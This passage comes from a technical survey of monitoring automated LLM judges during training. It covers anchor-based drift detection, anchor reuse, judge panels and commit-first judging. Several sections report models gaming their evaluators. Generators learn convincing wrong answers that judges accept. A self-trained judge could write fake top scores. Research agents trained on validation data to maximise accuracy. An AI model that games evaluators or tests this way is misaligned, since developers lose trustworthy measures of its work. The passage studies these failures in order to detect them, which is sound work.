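At the widest window, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. The anchors reacted sooner on TL;DR because the strict instruction lowered scores more there, by up to 0.23 compared with 0.15. Li's abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results do not support this. Only 120 runs involved a changed judge. Adding the runs with no change and those where only the product declined makes 240, but six of those 240 ended in the wrong verdict.

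Too few anchor checks can be worse than a missed detection. Under the artificial change, with 50 anchors checked every 20 items, the monitor flagged the product as the cause in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors checked every five items, the counts fell to 0 and 6. A team with the weaker check would have looked for a fault in the product even though it had none in half of those runs.

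Li also gave the anchor scores to two conventional detectors. The rolling z-test from the previous section raised a false alarm on 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams and 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams, compared with 3% of each for the e-process. A Page–Hinkley test with its threshold tuned on unchanged streams kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but detected the version switch in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

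The recommended setup's computing cost was about 0.64 times that of having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounted for 0.125 of that, the strong judge's sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. The widest guard window raised the total to as much as 0.73. A cheaper setup, at 0.21, missed most declines in the product. These figures exclude human labelling because the labels came with the datasets.

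Li's experiments favour the method because they replay stored scores. An unchanged judge therefore always gives an anchor the same score, and the baseline average is exact. A live judge's scores often vary between passes, so a baseline measured once has a small error. Over a long enough run, an e-process can flag that error as drift, so a developer should average several passes to set the baseline.

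### From an outside judge to an evaluator in the loop

Li's study involved no generator training, and its judge was an external model accessed through an API. Applying the results to an evaluator inside a training loop is therefore an extrapolation, and some parts of the design carry over better than others.

A training loop with a rented judge has the same problem as Li's product team. In a loop like Wang's, with 64 scored answers per step, one anchor check per five answers would give about 13 checks per step. If the judge changed as much as in the version switch, an alarm would need roughly 100 checks, or about eight steps. The training program would have applied about eight updates by then, so it should keep a checkpoint from before the earliest point at which the judge could have changed.

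A developer who deliberately changes the evaluator can detect a shift in its scores before it affects training, by having the new version rescore the whole anchor set before it scores any training answers. If the differences between old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 200 anchors measure the average shift with a standard error of 0.014, enough to detect a shift of 0.05. This takes 200 evaluations, about as many as three training steps. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model generates and evaluates, so every update changes the evaluator and the check has to run on every candidate update.

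The main process would need a different design, because Li's reacts only to falling scores and reward hacking raises them. A version that reacted to rising scores would also react to real improvement, so a "system" verdict would mean only that the generator's answers had changed, for better or worse.

Li's process also tracks averages, which can barely move while many individual scores change, as happened with correctness when the version changed. A gate for preference training should therefore also compare how well the old and new evaluators separate good anchors from bad ones. Li also pools all topics, so the monitor is slow to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, programming questions.

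### Stable anchors and new kinds of answers

An evaluator can pass every anchor check and still misjudge the generator's current answers. The clearest case is Zhou's frozen judge, which accepted a growing share of the generator's wrong answers during the run, even though its scores on any fixed set would have stayed the same apart from sampling noise. The generator had moved towards errors that the judge could not detect, and a set of older answers would have contained few of them.

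Li uses "judge drift" to mean a change in the judge itself, whereas *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on maintaining the instructions of automated judges, uses it to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it sees have changed. Fixed anchors detect only changes in the judge. To detect the loss of agreement, the developer has to label a sample of current answers and compare the evaluator's error on them with its error on the anchors. If the error grows on new answers but stays flat on the anchors, it is likely that the evaluator is unchanged and the generator now produces answers that the evaluator cannot judge reliably.

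Labels can also become outdated. The answer to an arithmetic problem stays valid indefinitely, but other labels depend on facts that change or on a standard of quality that the developer later revises. If a company decides that its assistant should give shorter answers, an evaluator with updated instructions will rate some anchors lower than their old labels, as people now would. Li acknowledges this limit and proposes relabelling the anchors periodically.

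### How repeated decisions wear out the anchors

An anchor set also becomes less useful as developers use it to choose between evaluators. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of an evaluator and keeps the one that agrees best with 200 labels. If true agreement is 80%, each measurement has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the best of the 20 will look about 5.3 points better than it is, assuming independent errors. Even without training on the labels, the developer has fitted the evaluator to chance features of those 200 items. A frozen evaluator avoids this because developers don't use the anchor results to change it.

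In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated 20,000 items with 10,000 random attributes each, gave every item a random label, and split the items equally into a training set and a holdout set. An imaginary analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could do better than 50% accuracy on such data, but this one scored above 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had also used that set to choose the attributes.

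They proposed a method called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each quantity the analyst wants to check, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training average, so that the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
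4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

For an evaluator, the training set would be labelled answers that the developer can inspect freely, and the anchors would be the holdout set. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% in the random-data experiment, but its formal guarantee requires far more data. Under the constants in the proof, a developer who wanted 100 answers from Thresholdout accurate to 0.05, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, would need about 55 million labelled items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use and ran the experiment with looser ones.

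A simpler argument from the same paper suits a gate that only accepts or rejects. Each decision reveals one bit, so after k decisions there are at most 2^k possible histories, and each history can lead to a different next candidate. If the anchor set is large enough to give a reliable estimate for every candidate that could arise, it doesn't matter which ones do. For scores between 0 and 1, standard bounds give the number of anchors that is enough to keep every estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability:

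| Use of the anchor set | Sufficient number of anchors |
|---|---|
| One check | 740 |
| 100 checks of evaluators fixed in advance | 1,660 |
| Up to 100 checks that depend on earlier results, retiring the set after the third alarm | 3,140 |
| 100 checks that depend on earlier results, with no limit on alarms | 14,600 |

A history with few alarms reveals little about the labelled items, so limiting the number of alarms avoids most of the harm from reusing them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same idea to build a gate. Its method, REUSE, shows a self-improving agent only the decision on each proposal and divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions.

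Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see a score each time. An attacker can exploit precise scores without learning anything about the task by submitting many random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeping those that score better than 50%, and taking a majority vote among them. The vote scores well on the leaderboard's items but no better than chance on any others.

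The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so most random submissions reveal almost nothing. Under ordinary scoring, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies it by 10, but multiplies the Ladder's worst-case bound by only about 1.26. A developer could apply the rule to evaluator versions by recording the best agreement with the anchors so far and reporting only clear improvements on it.

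In practice, reuse often does less damage than these worst cases. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating competition and found little overfitting even under ordinary scoring. They suggest that analysts who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

An automated loop may exploit a test set more thoroughly than people do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* describes a stress test in which an agent repeatedly changed its own memory and its method for selecting evidence, using the same 20 questions to propose and approve the changes. The average gain on those questions reached 24.44 points, but the gain on 100 separate questions diverged from it. The test used very few questions and changed no weights, so it shows the direction of the risk but not its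 likely size in weight training.

### Hiding, rotating and replacing items

The simplest protection is to hide the anchors and report only a decision or a rounded score. Restricting access to the anchors matters as well as limiting what is reported. In the stress tests of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), research agents instructed to maximize only validation accuracy consistently found that the best strategy was to train on the validation data itself. Similarly, a public dataset such as HelpSteer2 is a poor source of anchors for a training loop because the evaluator may already have trained on it.

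Hiding the items makes repairs slower, because a developer who knows that an evaluator failed, but not on which items, has to use other labelled data to find the fault. Wahi accepted this delay in PROCTOR, a program that splits its test cases once, keeps one part hidden for the whole run and releases only the pass rate for that part.

Wahi's hidden sets also show how little a small set can establish. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, a net gain of two hidden cases. Wahi considers this suite's result the only one strong enough to support a claim of generalisation. The other hidden sets had four to eight cases, so each case was worth 12 to 25 points.

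Rotating the anchors spreads the wear over several groups. A developer with 1,000 anchors could divide them into five groups of 200 and use one group at a time. Each check then has a standard error about 2.2 times that of the full set, so small changes in the evaluator take longer to detect. The groups will also differ in difficulty, so before switching, the developer has to score the old and new groups with the same evaluator, or the switch will look like drift. Rotation only slows the wear, because earlier decisions still affect a group when it comes back into use.

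Adding new items is the only full remedy, and the most expensive one. A developer who replaces 40 of 200 anchors each round, with three human ratings per new item, needs 120 ratings a round and replaces the whole set in five rounds. Consecutive sets share 160 items, so the developer can compare evaluators across the change, but those shared items have already influenced earlier decisions. Drawing the new items from the generator's latest answers also keeps the set closer to what the evaluator now scores.

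The people who label the new items may apply a different standard from those who labelled the old ones. The developer can check this as the testing agencies do, by having the new labellers rate some old anchors without seeing the original labels. The e-process needs a new baseline after each replacement, and each restart must use part of the original error allowance.

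## When evaluator and generator agree on wrong answers

Zhou's frozen judge accepted more wrong answers after training because the generator had learned to make them convincing. The full study shows how severe this problem can become and what can prevent it.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was both generator and judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. Answers that scored 0.5 or more were accepted. Preference optimisation then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones.

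A separate program compared the model's final answers to 1,319 test problems with the known solutions. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access to this check. Averaged over three runs, the share of its own answers that the model accepted as judge rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The frozen judge was a copy of the original model. On 128 of these problems, its acceptance rate on wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.89. With larger Qwen3 models in both roles, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 (8 billion parameters) and from 0.60 to 0.89 (14 billion). The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

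As a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. The judge–truth gap barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from preference optimisation itself.

The gap of 0.74 came from a generator that was usually wrong, and a developer shouldn't expect a similar gap from one that is usually right. Zhou deliberately suppressed the generator's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a short structured record with a final answer and a trace of the steps. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it works them out as a judge. When the generator could reason at length, its accuracy was 76–88% and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual questions, accuracy was 89% and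 the judge slightly underestimated it.

Chance also affects whether acceptance inflates. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B in both roles, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation.

### Where the extra acceptances come from

Let p be the judge's acceptance rate and EM the share of answers that exactly match the known solution. TPR is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers it accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

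p = EM × TPR + (1 − EM) × FPR

Zhou's starting values satisfy this equation:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

Even before training, 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. Zhou gives the detailed rates after training for one of the three runs:

0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.195 + 0.723 = 0.918

This is a little below the three-run average of 0.938. The contribution from correct answers hardly changed, so the whole rise in acceptance came from wrong ones.

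Subtracting EM from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × (1 − TPR)

A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap is at most 1 − EM, the share of answers that are wrong. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and the gap in Zhou's runs came within 0.07 of it. In a run where the generator reasoned at length and started at an accuracy of 0.836, the limit was 0.164 and the gap reached 0.086.

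Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but if EM is the current accuracy, the bound is arithmetic and cannot fail. It becomes a prediction only when a developer uses the accuracy from before training, which assumes that accuracy will not fall. In one of Wang's runs, with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge, accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. The final gap was about 0.98, far above the ceiling of 0.67 implied by the starting accuracy.

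### Why a panel of judges may not help

A developer might hope that judges from other companies would reject answers that had fooled the generator's own judge. Zhou had several models score the same answers. The table gives the results for one run, with discrimination again meaning acceptance of correct answers minus acceptance of wrong ones:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Discrimination, before | After |
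|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

If the three panel members made their mistakes independently, they would all accept a wrong answer with probability 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47. They actually did so at a rate of 0.55, barely below Llama's own rate of 0.57, so the other two judges rejected very few of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. After training, the panel's rate of accepting wrong answers averaged 0.65 across three runs.

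Training directly against the unanimous panel also failed. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges share errors even when no generator has trained against them. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

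effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

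More capable judges can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

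Majority voting can do worse than a single good model when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors less alike but doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok.

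A generator can also learn to agree with a judge that rejects correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama generator trained on its verdicts refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including ones that never appeared in training. When "I don't know" was blocked, it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

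A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, removing 85% of these capitals for one generator and 95% for another. Overall accuracy and the refusal rate looked normal, so a gate that monitored only those two would have missed the loss. Labelled checks therefore need to report results separately for each type of question.

### Replications and contrary results

Wang reproduced Zhou's central pattern using frozen judges that were separate from the generator, but found that the errors carried over less well to another model family. Wang had Llama 3.2 3B score wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. On a scale where 0 means Llama accepted no more wrong answers than before training and 1 means it accepted all of them, answers from generators trained against the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18. Answers from generators trained against two larger Qwen judges scored between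 0.07 and 0.36. An outside judge can therefore still be useful, but a developer can't know in advance which one will be.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics against a weaker frozen judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Accuracy on problems outside the training set started just below 67%, peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training against the flawed judge helped at first, as in the classic experiments on reward-model overoptimisation.

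Yue and Vance's results contrast more directly with Zhou's. When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, their generators mostly memorised it for that one question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. One plausible reason is that a short factual answer leaves little room for a convincing but faulty argument, unlike a mathematics solution with several steps. The KL penalty in their training may also have contributed.

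A small simulation provides weaker evidence, but the true quality of every output is known. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) assigned a fixed true quality to each of the 4,096 possible sequences of four symbols from a set of eight. One small neural network generated sequences and another judged them. With so few possible outputs, Sarr could calculate the generator's average quality without sampling error.

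When the judge and generator both kept training, true quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped, while the judge's average score continued to climb. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality ended at 0.45, compared with 0.72 for a frozen judge. Freezing the judge prevented it from drifting but hardly improved the generator, whose final quality was 1.61 instead of 1.59. Averaging several judges raised final quality to 1.75, mainly by avoiding one bad run, and updating the judge only once per ten generator updates raised it to 1.91.

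Sarr ran the basic setup five times. For each remedy, Sarr reports the best of several settings, which favours the remedies. The simulation contains no language, so it can't show how an answer becomes convincing. It does show that the judge's score can diverge from true quality in a very simple system.

### What a gate would have registered in Zhou's run

Zhou did not use a drift gate, so its likely readings have to be reconstructed from the published rates. The following figures are for the run with detailed results. The other judges' overall acceptance rates come from the decomposition above:

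| Drift statistic | Before | After | How a gate might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by the model's own judge | 0.72 | 0.92 | The generator has improved |
| Own judge's distance from Gemma's acceptance rate | 0.09 | 0.01 | The judges increasingly agree |
| Own judge's distance from Llama's acceptance rate | 0.18 | 0.33 | Something may be wrong |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.51 | 0.72 | The judge is misled more often |
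| Discrimination | 0.31 | 0.06 | The judge can barely tell right from wrong |

The score alone would have looked like success. Agreement between the generator and its judge would also have looked like success, because when a model judges itself, the acceptance rate is the share of its own answers that it approves.

Disagreement within a panel would have given contradictory signals, because Gemma's acceptance rate converged with that of the model's own judge while Llama's fell further behind. The growing gap with Llama could have justified a closer look without any labels. But it would not have been enough to decide whether to stop, since a strict judge that failed to recognise real progress would have produced the same gap.

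A frozen copy of the judge would have made matters worse if the developer had only its total score. The copy also accepted more of the new answers, so a crossed comparison would have attributed the rise to the generator, although accuracy had not improved. Zhou could use the frozen judge to find the problem because the study examined wrong answers separately, which requires labels.

The labelled check would have worked with a modest sample. With 128 fresh labelled answers before training and 128 after, the change in the judge–truth gap has a standard error of about 0.06. The observed change of 0.21 is more than three times the standard error.

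The same check would have given an even clearer warning before training began, when the gap was already 0.51. A gate that measures only drift would accept that gap as its baseline, so a developer should also set a limit on the judge's starting error rate and refuse to train against a judge that exceeds it.

For this purpose, Zhou proposes multiplying the judge's initial FPR by 1 − EM, which here gives 0.651 × 0.791 = 0.51. Across eight combinations of generator and judge in Wang's study, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how thoroughly the generator eventually fooled the judge. Eight combinations that share judges and generators are too few to set a reliable threshold.

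### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy, now called commit-first judging, required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. The judge accepts the generator's answer only if the two match.

When instructed to work out the problem while scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Having it commit to its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though the generator's answer remained visible throughout. The test used 128 problems with roughly 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is about one accepted wrong answer.

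If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Therefore

FPR ≤ 1 − S

where S is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong. Zhou puts S at about 0.93, which limits false acceptances to 7%. The 71.9% rate is far above that limit, so the judge that was told to work out the problem can't have done so independently. The answer in front of it must have influenced its solution.

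Zhou also trained the generator against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method stopped the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Zhou's setting was favourable because the judge could work out the right answer and the generator could not. In the runs with a Gemma generator, the solving judge also had 2,048 tokens to work with, while the ordinary judge had 256, so extra computation may explain some of the difference there. When a generator is at the limit of its ability, a judge with the same weights will often commit to the same wrong answer and then accept it.

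A weak judge can overstate the success rate more when it commits to its own solution first. Zhou had judges pick their preferred program from 16 attempts at each of 120 coding problems. Committing first reduced the overstatement from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

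In an independent test, Gozel (2026), *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search program kept the highest-scoring ones. On one task, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 of 96 in another received high scores but failed hidden tests, compared with none under commit-first judging.

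On a second task, the number of such programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's solution contained an error. In one run, the final programs scored 0.99 but passed 0.667 of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's faulty solution.

Gozel suggests testing the judge in advance by having it solve a sample of the tasks and grading its solutions against checks it has never seen. The evidence comes from four small tasks with one or two runs per condition, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the test requires few resources and directly measures the accuracy that commit-first judging depends on.

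Commit-first judging also needs answers that a program can compare. Two good summaries of the same article will rarely match, so a judge that accepted only its own version would reject most good work. Judges can misuse a reference answer even when they don't require a match. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference answer helped judges on questions with a single answer. But when they added a correct reference summary to the original news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision in finding errors that it had gained from the article. They didn't test commit-first judging, but a judge's own summary would probably cause similar trouble. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests instead, but this hasn't been tried yet.

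In debate, the method that Kenton and colleagues studied, a second copy of the generator criticises each solution, and the judge reads the criticism before deciding. The method doesn't depend on matching answers. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about 2 points higher than without the critic, and stayed near that peak for much longer. These results also come from mathematics, and the method needed careful tuning. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer text.

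## Evaluators that are trained along with the generator

A frozen judge's scores become less accurate as the generator trains, because the answers become less and less like the ones the judge was built for. A developer can keep the judge up to date by training it too, but this makes scores from different steps harder to compare, since a 0.7 at step 50 and a 0.7 at step 150 come from different judges.

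If retraining changes the scale of the judge's scores, it harms the gate more than the training. When a retrained judge adds 0.1 to every score, Wang's algorithm makes the same updates as before, but the mean score that a gate might track rises. Training is affected only if the new judge ranks the answers differently, which may be the purpose of retraining it.

### How quickly a trained judge goes out of date

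In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges evaluate answers from newer models. They divided nine open models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge could not identify the correct answer by recognising the style of a better model.

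They then trained three open models as judges, with three training methods each, on 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. A verdict counted as right only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so tossing a coin would score 25%. These are the results for the method that combines imitation of good verdicts with preference optimisation:

| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
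|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers in all nine combinations of model and method, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. The same models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points without any training as judges, so outdated training does not explain the whole drop. The strong models' mistakes are probably harder to detect.

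The gain from retraining is a cleaner measure because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining helped in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, the gain was 1.3 to 4.4 points. Retraining did little damage to the judging of older answers. On the mathematics problems, the change for those answers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

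A training loop would more naturally keep training the existing judge than start again. Singh and colleagues tried this with preference optimisation and concluded that starting again then has little further advantage on strong models' answers. Their detailed scores contradict this:

| Judge | Old judge | Old judge with further training | Judge trained afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
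| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The fresh judges were still 3.6 to 4.3 points ahead. The numbers plotted in support of the conclusion match the gain from further training, not the fresh judges' remaining advantage. Continuous training does not necessarily keep a judge up to date, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because the further training took about 1,000 steps and the fresh training about 2,800.

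Nearly all the trained judges did worse on problems that had not appeared in their training than on problems that had, by as much as 10.2 points, even though the answers they judged were new in both cases. A developer who tests a retrained judge only on familiar questions will overestimate how well it does on new ones.

None of the generators in this study had trained against the judges, so the losses come from ordinary differences between models. A generator that trains on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses, as Zhou's did.

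### A fixed and a moving judge compared

Stranges and Yang compared the two choices in *What Is Missing*. Their judge writes a short note on what an answer lacks. A separate model converts the answer and the note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is how similar the two lists are. An answer with nothing missing gets the maximum score.

They trained Llama 3 8B by preference optimisation on its own answers. In one version, the judge was a frozen copy of the original model. In the other, the model judged with its current weights, so every update also changed the judge. After training, GPT-4o mini compared each version's answers to 1,000 test prompts with those of the original model:

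| Judge during training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 52.0% |
| Moving judge | 51.3% |
| Ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
| Random choices | 49.9% |

With 1,000 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 0.7-point difference between the fixed and moving judges could easily be chance. Stranges and Yang report that none of the results reached statistical significance. Four standard benchmarks also showed no difference from the original model.

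The training loss fell almost twice as far with the fixed judge, by 0.0059 compared with 0.0033 for the moving judge. This fits the paper's hypothesis that a moving judge gives the generator an unstable target. A lower loss shows only that the generator matched its judge's choices more closely, not whether those choices were good.

Sarr's simulation provides clearer evidence that an evaluator trained along with the generator can get worse, although only in a very small system. The results of the experiment that measured such an evaluator in the most detail were the opposite of what Stranges and Yang hypothesized.

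### A judge that trains on its own checks

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained a model to evaluate text and used the same model to score its evaluations. Here the judge is the model in training, so it has the role of the generator. A copy called the checker is the evaluator. One training step works as follows:

1. The judge receives a conversation, a response written by another model, and a list of criteria for that response.
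2. It writes eight separate evaluations, each with step-by-step reasoning and a YES or NO for every criterion.
3. The checker reads each evaluation and scores it from 0 to 4, according to how many verdicts seem correct and how clear the reasoning is.
4. The algorithm compares the eight scores and makes the better-scoring evaluations more likely.
5. The checker receives the judge's new weights.

The reward uses no human labels or stronger model. The idea is that judging a response and checking a judgment use much the same skill, so improvement in one should carry over to the other. A filter discards evaluations in the wrong format, including any that contain the markers reserved for the checker's score. Without this filter, the judge could learn to write a fake score of 4 into its own evaluation.

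An earlier design failed. In that version the checker also replied YES or NO, once for each criterion, and the reward was the share of YES replies. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting score as

S = aU + bB + noise

where U is the quality of the judge's reasoning, B is the model's general tendency to write YES, and a and b are the weights of these two influences. The judge and checker share their weights, so an update that makes YES more likely in the judge's verdicts also makes it more likely in the checker's replies. The reward then rises without any improvement in the reasoning.

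The table compares the two formats between steps 10 and 100, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| | Checker replies YES or NO | Checker gives a score from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share of YES verdicts | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.707 → 0.695 |
| Reward | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

The reward rose more in the version that learned nothing, so a gate on the mean score would have favored that version. The share of YES verdicts can be measured without labels and would have been a useful warning, but not proof, because a correct judge also outputs YES more often when responses improve.

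The new format clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't fully establish why. Scoring the whole evaluation from 0 to 4 is also a different task for the checker than answering YES or NO on each criterion, and this difference may itself have improved the reward. Liu and colleagues claim only that the change greatly reduces b, and they accept that other shortcuts may remain.

### Building a monitor from two kinds of error

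The checker's scores can become unreliable later in training, so Liu and colleagues built a monitor from 100 prompts not used in training. The prompts cover about 250 difficult criteria, and people verified the correct verdict for each criterion. Every ten steps, the judge writes four evaluations for each prompt and the checker scores them.

Let A be the share of criteria that the judge gets right. For each evaluation, let S be the checker's score and U the score it should have given, which is 4 times the share of correct verdicts. The checker's error is

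e = average of |S − U| / 4

Training depends on the differences between scores. For two evaluations i and j, the error in the difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate errors:

|(S_i − S_j) − (U_i − U_j)| / 4 ≤ |S_i − U_i| / 4 + |S_j − U_j| / 4

Each term on the right averages e, so the average error in a difference is at most 2e. Adding the judge's own error rate, 1 − A, gives a total between 0 and 3. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 turns it into a measure where higher is better:

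V = 1 − [(1 − A) + 2e] / 3 = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

In the main run, with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, V was highest at step 130. The judge's accuracy was 0.737 and the checker's average error was 1.03 points out of 4, so e was about 0.26 and V came to 0.742. Training continued to step 200. In the table, the values of V before training and at step 200 follow from the published accuracy and error:

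| | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on RubricBench (choosing the better response) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
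| Accuracy on ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Checker's average error, out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| V | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the difficult criteria, but its accuracy on the full set fell below its starting value, so it must have got worse on the easier ones. A developer who monitored only the difficult criteria would have kept the checkpoint from step 180, which beat the original model on two of the four outside benchmarks, whereas the checkpoint from step 130 beat it on all four.

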